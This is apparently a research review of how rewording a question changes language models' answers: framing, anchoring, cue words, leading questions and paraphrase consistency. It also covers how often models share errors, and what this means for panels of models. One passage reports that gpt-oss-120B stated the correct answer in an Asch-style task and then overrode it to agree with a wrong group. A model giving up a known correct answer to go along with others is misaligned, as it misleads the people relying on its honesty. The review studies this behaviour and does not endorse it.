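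Larger models were not necessarily more stable. Llama-3.1-70B, with almost nine times as many parameters as the main Llama model, changed its decision 86% of the time. Answering by coin toss would change the decision only about half the time, so random variation cannot explain a rate this high. Something must have pushed the model away from its original answers, and the frames pushed in that direction.

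Telling the small models to evaluate the situation objectively raised the measured flip rate to between 51% and 53% for all three, close to what coin tosses would produce. The paper's appendix attributes this to the instructions, which often changed the models' answers even without a frame. An investigator who adds an instruction to one version of a question therefore has to add it to the other, or the instruction's effect will look like a framing effect. Hwang and colleagues had more success suppressing framing effects by directly altering the models' internal activity, which reduced the flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama and by smaller amounts for the other two.

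### Gains and losses in advice

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* is closer to the disease problem because it rewords only a probability. Its main experiment used 240 decisions about health, money, education or work, and legal matters. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Two people reviewed every scenario to check that its gain and loss versions were equivalent. Seven models then replied "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each decision at four levels of probability. Repeated trials showed that framing caused far more disagreement than chance did.

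The recommendation changed in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", and in most of them the loss wording made the advice one step more cautious. In 1,301 cases the model was uncertain about the gain version and said "no" to the loss version, and in another 681 it said "yes" to the gain version and was uncertain about the loss version. Together these make up 92% of all the changes.

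GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the study, changed its recommendation most often, in 63% of comparisons. Newer models changed theirs less often, but the rate was still 33% for GPT-5, slightly higher than the 29% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its recommendation in 23% of comparisons and never switched directly between "yes" and "no". These models have successors now, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

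Wording mattered most when success was unlikely. The models also rated each action's risk from 1 to 5, and the loss version raised this rating by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. Three people who did not know which version a reply came from also judged that the models presented the actions as riskier in response to the loss versions.

The choice of answer categories has a large effect on what such a test finds. If the models had been limited to two answers, many of the uncertain replies would have become "yes" or "no", and the number of direct reversals could have been much higher or lower. A panel could also move from a consensus on "uncertain" to a consensus on "no", which would count as a reversed consensus even though the models had only become somewhat more cautious. Reporting changes that involve "uncertain" separately avoids treating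 them as full reversals.

The researchers then tried two ways of making the advice more consistent, using three of the models and 32 of the scenarios. Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing lowered the rate of changed recommendations from 34% to 23%. Including both probabilities in every prompt lowered it to 6.7%, which is about the rate the researchers found when they repeated a question unchanged. But this second method turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence, so the result does not show that the models had become less sensitive to framing. Users can still apply the method, because anyone who knows one of the two probabilities can calculate the other and include both.

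## Why agreement on factual questions can also flip

Reasonable people can disagree about the disease problem or the voting game, so a panel of models can change its answer to either without being wrong about any fact. But models also change their answers to sums and diagnoses, which have correct answers. Some models do not know the answer and rely on whatever the prompt offers. Others could work it out but respond to the wording, or treat the wording as a clue. These questions are still factual, even when the models' answers change.

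A panel's consensus reverses only if most of the models move to the same new answer, so the direction of a rewording's effect matters as much as its size.

### Suggested numbers and missing knowledge

When people estimate a quantity, their estimates tend to drift toward any number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Someone who has considered whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometers will usually give a higher estimate of its length than someone who has considered whether it is longer than 500. Bose tested gpt-oss-120B for this effect with one set of quantities from general knowledge and another about invented commodities.

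The anchoring index measures how much of a change in the suggested number carries over to the estimate. If raising the suggested number by 100 raises the estimate by 49, the index is 0.49, about the same as for people. For the general-knowledge quantities, the model's median index was 0. It gave the answer it knew and ignored the suggestion. For the invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model roughly repeated the suggested number. Naming the experiment made little difference, although it had a large effect on the same model's answers to the disease problem. In 3% to 4% of the invented cases, the model rejected an implausibly small suggestion and gave a far larger estimate.

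Bose points out that repeating the number may be rational, since it is arguably the best guess when the prompt contains no other information about an invented quantity. People differ from the model because they often know a little about a quantity and adjust partway toward the suggestion. The experiment included no quantities on which the model had partial information, so it could not show whether the model would also adjust partway.

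A panel of models that doesn't know a quantity could completely change its consensus when a question is reworded. If one version gives 40 as an example of an answer and another gives 90, models that repeat the suggested number will agree on 40 for the first and 90 for the second. A shared cue can therefore make models that don't know the answer look as united as models that follow a custom. Bose tested anchoring on only one model, so it is unclear how many others would copy the number so closely. Investigators should still use the same example numbers in both versions, or none.

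Another of Bose's experiments shows that a model can flip even when it knows the answer. It adapted Solomon Asch's study of conformity, in which participants judge which of three lines matches a reference line after hearing other people all give the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as a routine task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named Asch's experiment. When it followed the group, it stated the correct answer before overriding it. Two Llama models almost never followed the group under either prompt. Naming the experiment would therefore usually change a panel of these three models from unanimous to split two to one, with the majority still correct.

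### Cue words in arithmetic problems

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, tested whether a single word can change a model's answer to an arithmetic problem. Each of their 300 problems describes what two people did, such as how much each spent on several purchases. The model must say whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first person's. The researchers wrote a neutral version and versions that added the word "more", "less" or "equal" at the beginning or end of the prompt, either in a direct question or in a passing remark. The quantities and the correct answer stayed the same.

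Overall accuracy would not show whether the cue words biased models toward the matching answers, so the researchers calculated a separate error rate for each answer. For "equal", they took the problems where that answer is wrong and calculated the percentage on which a model gave it anyway. There are 206 such problems, so a model that answers "equal" on 103 of them has an error rate of 50%.

The six models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Qwen2.5-7B and a smaller model from each of their families. With neutral wording, the models rarely answered "equal" when it was wrong. With "equal" in the prompt, they did so up to 94% of the time. The smaller models often erred toward the cue word more than 90% of the time. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

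Errors this frequent must overlap. If three models each give the same wrong answer on 90% of a set of problems, each avoids it on only 10%, so at least one model avoids it on at most 30% of the problems. All three must therefore agree on the wrong answer for at least 70%. A panel of small models could easily agree on "more" under one wording and "equal" under another, reversing its consensus on a question of simple arithmetic.

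Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not always follow the cue word. With the cue at the beginning, it wrongly answered "more" 26% of the time under neutral wording, 20% after a direct question with "more" and 51% after a remark with "less". In the paper's example of such a remark, the first person "often spends less", but the answer compares the second person with the first, so the remark presumably implies "more". Sonnet may have followed the meaning of the remark while other models followed the word. If so, the same cue would make models in a mixed panel disagree.

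When the researchers told the models to reason freely before answering, most error rates fell below 30%. The models could therefore do much of the arithmetic, and the wording had interfered with it. A stricter answer format left larger effects, but some of these were scoring errors. For example, a model might correctly work out that the second person spent more but report that the first person spent less, and the program would record "less" and count the answer as wrong.

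### Naming an answer in the question

People often include a possible answer in a question, as when a patient asks "Is this the flu?" instead of "What do I have?" Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Framing QA*, using cases from law, medicine and finance. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local store has closed, and the model has to choose the category of legal problem. The facts stay the same, but some versions of the question name the correct category, "courts", and others name a wrong one, such as "consumer".

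The study used nine open models. The table below gives their accuracy on multiple-choice questions that name an option without giving a reason for it.

| Model | Correct option named | Wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 80% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% |
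| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% |

All nine models did worse when the question named a wrong option, and six fell below 50% accuracy. If the models mostly switched to the option in the question, a panel of the smaller ones would often reverse its consensus. The larger models in each family were less affected, with a gap of only six points for Llama 3.1 70B.

The models' inconsistency is probably due in part to ignorance. On neutral questions, which named no option, they were right only 55% to 62% of the time. Some of their correct answers must have been guesses, which rewording can easily change. Kim and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to a failure to treat equivalent questions alike, not to a lack of knowledge, but with accuracy this low, both could easily contribute.

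Their strictest result is that no model answered every version of any single case correctly in the yes-or-no part of the benchmark. This is less damning than it looks, because each case had about 63 versions on average, and a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each one right would get all 63 right only 53% of the time. Some versions were also ambiguous. When a case concerns the courts, the benchmark's correct answer to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is "no", but in ordinary English that reply might mean "no, it isn't a courts question".

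Errors also clustered in particular cases. Llama 3.1 70B answered every multiple-choice version correctly for 40% of the cases. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so for about one case in two million. Some answers stay correct under nearly any rewording while others are repeatedly wrong, which limits what extra rewordings can add.

Some of the benchmark's answers may also be conventions. A customer who wants to sue a store has a problem that involves the courts and arguably consumer issues too. "Courts" is the correct answer only under the benchmark's scheme for sorting legal problems, and a different scheme might put the case in another category. A question with an answer key can still be a matter of convention, so some of the flips may have come from rival ways of classifying the cases.

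### Questions that invite agreement

Yes-or-no questions often suggest which reply the speaker expects. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, rewrote such questions by substituting synonyms or antonyms, or by adding a weaker or stronger phrase that seeks agreement. Many of the models answered "yes" more often when the question sought agreement. Answers were especially inconsistent when an antonym was substituted, although they could change in either direction.

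A shared lean toward "yes" can reverse a consensus when the two versions make opposite claims, as in the North Sea fish example. Takayama and colleagues found some of these tendencies in models that had only learned to predict text, and later training to make them useful assistants did not fully remove the tendencies. Models from different developers may therefore share the lean because they learned from similar writing.

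Wording that seeks agreement can make some models agree less. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, 35 agreed significantly less often with a statement ending in "right?" than with a neutral question. Compared with the neutral question, Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 points with "right?" and rose by 14 points with "maybe?". Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by an average of 27 points. Replacing one tag with the other would therefore move nearly every model in a panel in the same direction, while replacing a neutral question with "right?" could move models in different directions.

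These statements were about advice on which option to choose, so the results do not show how often the tags change factual answers. "Maybe" also weakens the claim, which explains part of the difference. A person can agree that an option may be suitable without agreeing that it is the right choice.

### Patients' questions about treatments

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models positive and negative versions of questions that patients might ask, such as "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" Both versions came with the same summaries of clinical trials. Another model classified each reply by whether it reported that the treatment raised the medical outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or left this uncertain.

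Replies to opposite versions of a question agreed 72.0% of the time, while two replies to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time. So about 24 of the 28 points of disagreement between opposite versions would have occurred anyway, and the wording added about four. The researchers repeated only the positive question to measure this background variation. If negative questions produce more varied answers on their own, some of those four points could also be noise.

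The effect was larger in longer conversations. The researchers wrote four-turn exchanges in which the patient became increasingly convinced that the treatment was good or bad. Agreement in these exchanges fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. Replacing medical terms with plain language made no clear difference.

Agreement fell in all eight models, but their conclusions may have moved in different directions. When the question was negative, one model could have become more favorable to a treatment and another less favorable, and both would count as less consistent. The study did not report which way the conclusions moved. An average change of four points is small. It could break a panel's narrow consensus, but reversals should be rare.

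### Consistency on easy questions

Much newer models also fail to give the same answer every time, even when the question is easy. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* that small models typically answered only 50% to 85% of multiple-choice questions consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. Large models do far better, but Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found gaps in their consistency too in *Humanity's First Exam*.

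Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

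Most of this drop could come from requiring several correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The score of 86% therefore does not imply that the models were unusually sensitive to the variants. Faisal (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that some variants changed the objects or the layout as well as the wording, which can change the correct answer. 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the results may not carry over to questions in plain text. The questions were also harder for models than typical easy questions, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had answered incorrectly.

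Occasional mistakes like these rarely change a panel's consensus. If ten models are each right 97% of the time and err independently, at least eight will be right on 99.7% of the questions. The exam measured whether each model was correct, but not whether several models gave the same wrong answer, so we can't use it to estimate how often a consensus would reverse.

### When the wording carries information

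A model can also change its answer because the two wordings give it different evidence. A speaker who can describe something in two ways usually has a reason for choosing one of them. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie developed this idea in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006). People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, and "half full" if it used to be empty. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably suspect that the glass was once full.

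A speaker's choice of wording can carry information that justifies different answers to a factual question. Suppose doctors describe a treatment by its success rate 80% of the time if it is better than the usual one, but only 40% of the time if it is worse, and otherwise by its failure rate. A listener who starts out thinking the two are equally likely, and then hears that the treatment works for 70% of patients, should put the probability that it is better at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If the listener hears instead that it fails for 30%, the probability should be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. A panel of models that reasoned this way would switch from "better" to "worse" when the wording changed, without any model making a mistake.

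*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes an account of framing effects in economic games in which calling a game a "stock market game" changes what players believe about their opponent's altruism. It also reviews evidence that many framing effects come from the language itself, which would not require a change in belief.

The argument from speakers' choices applies only when the listener believes that someone chose the wording for a reason. In an experiment, the researcher usually assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the case, although participants may not know this. The answer should also change only in proportion to the strength of the clue, so a slight hint cannot justify near certainty. The argument also does not excuse the errors on Shafiei and colleagues' arithmetic problems, where the prompt contains everything needed to work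 out the answer.

David Mandel made a different argument about the disease problem in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). He proposed that people often take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, just as someone who says "I have $20" may have $25. On this reading, the sure program saves 200 people or more, while the gamble saves 200 on average. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, the sure program saves 200 people or fewer. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible should then choose the sure program in the first version and the gamble in the second, which is what most participants did.

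In Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the problem used the wording "exactly 200" and appeared when it used "at least 200". Other researchers have not always found this. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson added "exactly" and still found a framing effect, and in 2016 Chick, Reyna and Corbin reported that the effect survived after they resolved the ambiguity for participants. Mandel's reading may explain why some people switch, but probably not the whole effect.

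If either argument applies to a pair of wordings, the wordings are not equivalent for the question at hand. Then the second premise of the argument from flips to convention fails, and the flip may be a reasonable response to two different questions.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing this in models. Each model read about a choice between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as lives saved or lives lost. It could then open up to two, three or four of seven cards with further details, or none in the control condition. If the models had been using the wording to fill in missing information, the cards should have reduced its influence. The gap in choices between the two wordings shrank in most models, but it came within ten percentage points of zero in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit. In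 ten combinations the wording still clearly influenced the choice, and six were inconclusive. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

This is some evidence against the idea that the models were only filling in missing details, but the test was indirect. Most cards contained facts that counted against the gamble, so reading them could have narrowed the gap by making the safe option more attractive under both wordings. The models also chose which cards to open, mostly those about the worst case and the reliability of the estimates. The study left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had earlier found them largely insensitive to this kind of framing.

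More direct tests would be easy to run. An investigator could add "exactly" to both versions, or ask the model whether more than 200 people might survive under the sure program. The investigator could also test Sher and McKenzie's idea by explaining in the prompt that a coin toss decided which wording to use. If the models' answers then stopped flipping, the models had probably been inferring something from the speaker's choice of wording.

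### How well stability predicts a correct answer

Since so many things can change a correct answer, stability might not be a reliable sign of correctness. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested this in *Is This Your Final Answer?* with 16 models on six benchmarks. They placed an irrelevant sentence before each question instead of rewording it. For example, a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace began with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They collected 30 answers to the original question and 30 to versions with such sentences. Their cross-contextual consistency score is 1 minus a measure of the distance between the two sets of answers, so a higher score means greater stability.

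The table gives the AUROC for this score and for two simpler ones, which measure agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged question and agreement across paraphrases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong answer, with ties counting as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

| Benchmark | Added sentence | Unchanged question | Paraphrases |
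|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| Long factual answers (FActScore) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| Short factual answers (SimpleQA) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| High school statistics (MMLU) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

Stability predicted correctness quite well for arithmetic but hardly at all for statistics. Wu and colleagues found that models were consistently wrong on a sizable group of questions in the statistics benchmark, which weakens any score that rewards consistency.

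Paraphrasing did worse than repeating the question on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes change a question's meaning when they paraphrase it. A correct answer may then change because the question did, but the change is still scored as instability. The differences are small, between 0.01 and 0.04, but they suggest that automatic rewording can add more noise than information. An investigator who uses paraphrases should have people check them.

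### How often a flip would be mistaken for a convention

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule used invented flip rates. Published results make it possible to replace two of them with rough estimates.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause other models to make mistakes. They then tested these paraphrases on questions that each model had originally answered correctly. A single paraphrase made 4.5% to 9.9% of GPT-5's answers wrong, depending on the set of questions and the paraphrasing model. When GPT-5 was given five paraphrases of each question, it answered at least one incorrectly for 12% to 26% of the questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single paraphrase made 23% to 55% of answers wrong. Ordinary paraphrases would presumably cause fewer errors. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since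 models can answer correctly once by luck.

The AUROC then gives a rough idea of how often wrong answers flip. If a test has only two outcomes, stable and flipped, then

AUROC = (1 + *w* − *c*)/2,

where *w* is the share of wrong answers that flip and *c* is the share of correct answers that flip. Suppose *c* is 0.10, the upper end of GPT-5's range for a single paraphrase. With the paraphrase AUROC for arithmetic, 0.841, *w* is 0.78. With the one for statistics, 0.547, *w* is only 0.19.

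In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 600 concerned known facts, 200 conventions and 200 unknown facts. At a flip rate of 0.10, the known facts produce 60 flips. If half of the conventions flip, they produce 100, as before. The unknown facts produce about 39 flips at the statistics rate and 156 at the arithmetic rate. Factual questions would then account for 50% to 68% of all flips, so treating every flip as a sign of convention would be wrong at least half the time.

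More generally, let *f* be the average flip rate for factual questions and *g* the rate for conventions. Most flips come from conventions only if conventions make up more than *f*/(*f* + *g*) of the questions. This threshold is 20% to 35% in the example, and would fall to 11% to 21% if every convention flipped. Nobody has measured *g*, so an investigator who knew only that a panel's answer had flipped could not tell which range applies.

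These calculations use rates for single models, and a panel can do better or worse. Suppose ten models all know the answer and each has a 10% chance of changing it when the wording changes. If they change independently, at least eight will keep the correct answer 93% of the time. If the new wording shifts them all toward the same answer, as naming a wrong option did in Kim and colleagues' study, they may all change on the same questions. The consensus could then reverse on up to 10% of questions, whereas independent changes would almost never reverse it.

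## Agreement that survives rewording without tracking a fact

Models' agreement can survive rewording even when their answer reflects no fact, just as rewording can change their answer to a factual question. Some requests have many good answers, and models may settle on the same one however the request is phrased. Other questions have one correct answer, but the models share a mistake that persists when the question is reworded. In both cases, the stable agreement looks the same as agreement that tracks a fact.

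### One metaphor from many models

Creative requests show this most clearly, because no choice of metaphor is a mistake. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for testing. For the main results, each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, at settings that encourage variety.

The answers were compared using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, scored 0.81.

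The best-known example comes from asking models for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the models' 1,250 answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In an appendix, they also paraphrased the request, asking models to "create", "compose", "come up with" or "generate" a metaphor. They print answers from three models, and every one compares time to a river. They did the same with a request for a paragraph about how the internet shaped society, and the models kept calling its effects "profound". Because they picked these examples to illustrate repetition, the examples show that an answer can survive rewording but don't show how often this happens.

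### How similar the answers really are

A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar two answers to the same request would be if they expressed different ideas. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11, and any two answers that stay on topic would score higher.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from the original answers of 43 models by pairing answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as one metaphor about a river and another about a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same request.

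Some of the effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as the original study's threshold for convergence. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs did. However, that test compared repeated answers from a single model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with each other.

Another of the original measurements does compare models. For each request, Jiang and colleagues found the 50 answers most similar to one another and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if every model had a distinctive answer, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody knows what the count would be for 25 writers who think differently.

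There is also no human comparison. Human writers might often choose the river metaphor too, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people online but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A human comparison would show whether models are less varied than people. It would matter less for the rewording test, because being popular with people or models does not make a metaphor a fact.

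### "River" under two wordings

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the claim about two clusters. They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Claude Fable 5 then read every answer, along with the original study's answers from 43 models, and recorded what each one compared time to.

| | Newer models | Original authors' models |
|---|---|---|
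| Request | "Write a metaphor about time" | "Write a metaphor involving time" |
| Models | 15 | 43 |
| Answers | 750 | 2,150 |
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The newer models' shares add up to more than 100% because answers that offer several metaphors count once for each. In both sets, river is by far the most common of many images, and weaving is not even second. The models did agree on river, but it was wrong to describe their answers as two clusters.

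A summary statistic could easily have hidden this. The effective number of images is

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of image *i*. Two equally common images give exactly 2. The 617 answers from the newer models that committed to one metaphor give 1.86, which looks like two clusters. Yet 85% of those answers use the river, and the rest are spread over several other images.

The two requests differ by one word, "about" or "involving", and no model answered both. River was the most common answer to both, so its popularity doesn't depend on one exact phrase or one group of models. The gap of about ten points could come from the wording, the models or both, and the comparison cannot show how often rewording changes a given model's choice. A proper test would give both requests to the same models and repeat each request unchanged to measure chance variation.

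Time is also an unusually favorable example. Of the 11 other topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, food and the internet, only one had a more dominant idea. On average, a topic's most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labeling model could classify, which is below an eight-in-ten threshold for consensus.

Stronger changes to the request did reduce agreement. For example, the researchers told the same 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose another approach. Under the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the share of answers the labeling model could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

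These prompts change which answers are good, so they are not reformulations. "Time is a river" is a reasonable reply to a request for a metaphor but a poor reply to a request for a startling one. Using these prompts in a rewording test would measure whether models follow a new instruction. Since the metaphor seems to survive neutral changes such as "compose" for "write", the test could easily classify agreement on it as factual.

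### Steady answers about values

Questions about values can produce stable answers too. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested this on now-obsolete models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and checked the English paraphrases by hand. For example, "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" became "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?"

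The researchers measured paraphrase consistency, which compares answers to different wordings of one question. They also measured topic consistency, which compares answers to related questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. Someone could reasonably answer those two questions differently, so only paraphrase consistency corresponds to a rewording test.

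Both use the same measure of distance. For each wording, the model's answer is a probability distribution, such as 70% support and 30% opposition. The measure finds a central distribution *C* that is as close as possible to all of these answers, then averages their distances from it. The distance between an answer *P* and the center *C* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

*D*(*P*, *C*) = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *C* ln(*C*/*M*),

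where *M* is the average of *P* and *C*, and each sum runs over the possible answers.

Suppose a model supports euthanasia with certainty in one wording and opposes it with certainty in another. The center of the two answers is an even split, and each answer's divergence from it is 0.216. Moore and colleagues give a maximum of about 0.46 for questions with two answers, the square root of 0.216, so their published scores appear to be square roots of the divergence. On that scale, a model that moves from 70% support to 30% reverses its majority answer but scores only 0.14, so a low score does not guarantee that the answer stayed the same.

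The larger models were about as consistent as human participants, or more so. They were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as Thanksgiving and national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. On related questions, Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent for uncontroversial topics, while the difference for GPT-4o was about 17%.

Whether to support a Thanksgiving tradition is a question of values, as is whether to permit euthanasia. Answers were more stable on topics that people disagree about less, regardless of whether the topic was factual. The models may have been trained on many texts that approve of Thanksgiving and few that oppose it. An investigator who treated stable answers as facts would therefore tend to mistake popular values for facts.

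A habit of answering "yes" could explain part of the gap in topic consistency. In the English questions about the United States, "yes" meant support 94% of the time for uncontroversial topics but 65% for controversial ones. A model that always said "yes" would therefore look more consistent on the uncontroversial topics. Paraphrase consistency avoids this problem because "yes" should mean the same thing in every paraphrase. The models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics by this measure.

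*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examines whether models attend first to a living subject or an object when one has to wait. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased 285 prompts under instructions to keep every physical detail and add no hazards or moral rules. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, which left 262. Across four models, they found no statistically reliable change in how often the living subject came first after paraphrasing.

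This result concerns the overall rate, so individual decisions could have changed in opposite directions and canceled out. Still, it suggests that a model's priorities can survive careful paraphrasing. Elkins and Chun found much less stable answers to the moral dilemmas in their studies, but they replaced "should" with "should not", a more demanding change. The same value judgment could therefore pass a paraphrasing test and fail a negation test.

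### Shared wrong answers

Models often share mistakes on questions that have correct answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined existing answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two models' answers matched on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
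|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, while the HELM questions have four. With three wrong options, a match rate of about 60% would result if three-quarters of the errors went to one option and an eighth to each of the other two.

Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Choosing the best model from each company therefore does not guarantee that their mistakes are independent. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. Liu found two such cases among six apparent errors on GPQA.

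A panel can also contain near-duplicate models without the investigator knowing. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Random choice is an easy baseline to beat because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide. They then calculated

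κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected),

where "observed" is how often the pair gave the same wrong answer, out of all the cases in which at least one of them was wrong. A κ of 0 means that the pair shared no more errors than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

Pairs of models still shared more errors than this baseline predicts. Their average κ was about 0.14, whether their answers to the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues used were among the most or the least similar in meaning. Models that give similar answers to open-ended requests are therefore not especially likely to make the same factual mistakes.

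Similar patterns in the text were more informative about shared errors than similar meanings were. Tieman and Markou measured how much space a file-compression program saves by compressing two models' answers together, after adjusting for how often each character appears. The average κ was 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.09 for the pairs with the least similar. This measure might help an investigator choose a more independent panel, although even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected.

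### Errors in law and forecasting

The same problem appears with specialized questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

That figure is hard to compare with the leaderboard results. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model missed would automatically count as 100%. If two models failed and chose at random, the average would be 67%.

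The majority vote provides clearer evidence. The models had an average accuracy of about 75%. If they had erred independently, more than half of them would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

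Forecasting questions have a clear answer once the outcome is known. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Removing questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the figure, to 0.78.

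This correlation overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so both models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters give unrelated probabilities with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of each forecaster's errors is 0.2² + 0.25 = 0.29, and their covariance is 0.25. The correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their forecasts are unrelated.

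Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is useful only if both figures come from the same method and similar questions. A better test would correlate the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. The outcome is constant within each group, so it cannot create a correlation.

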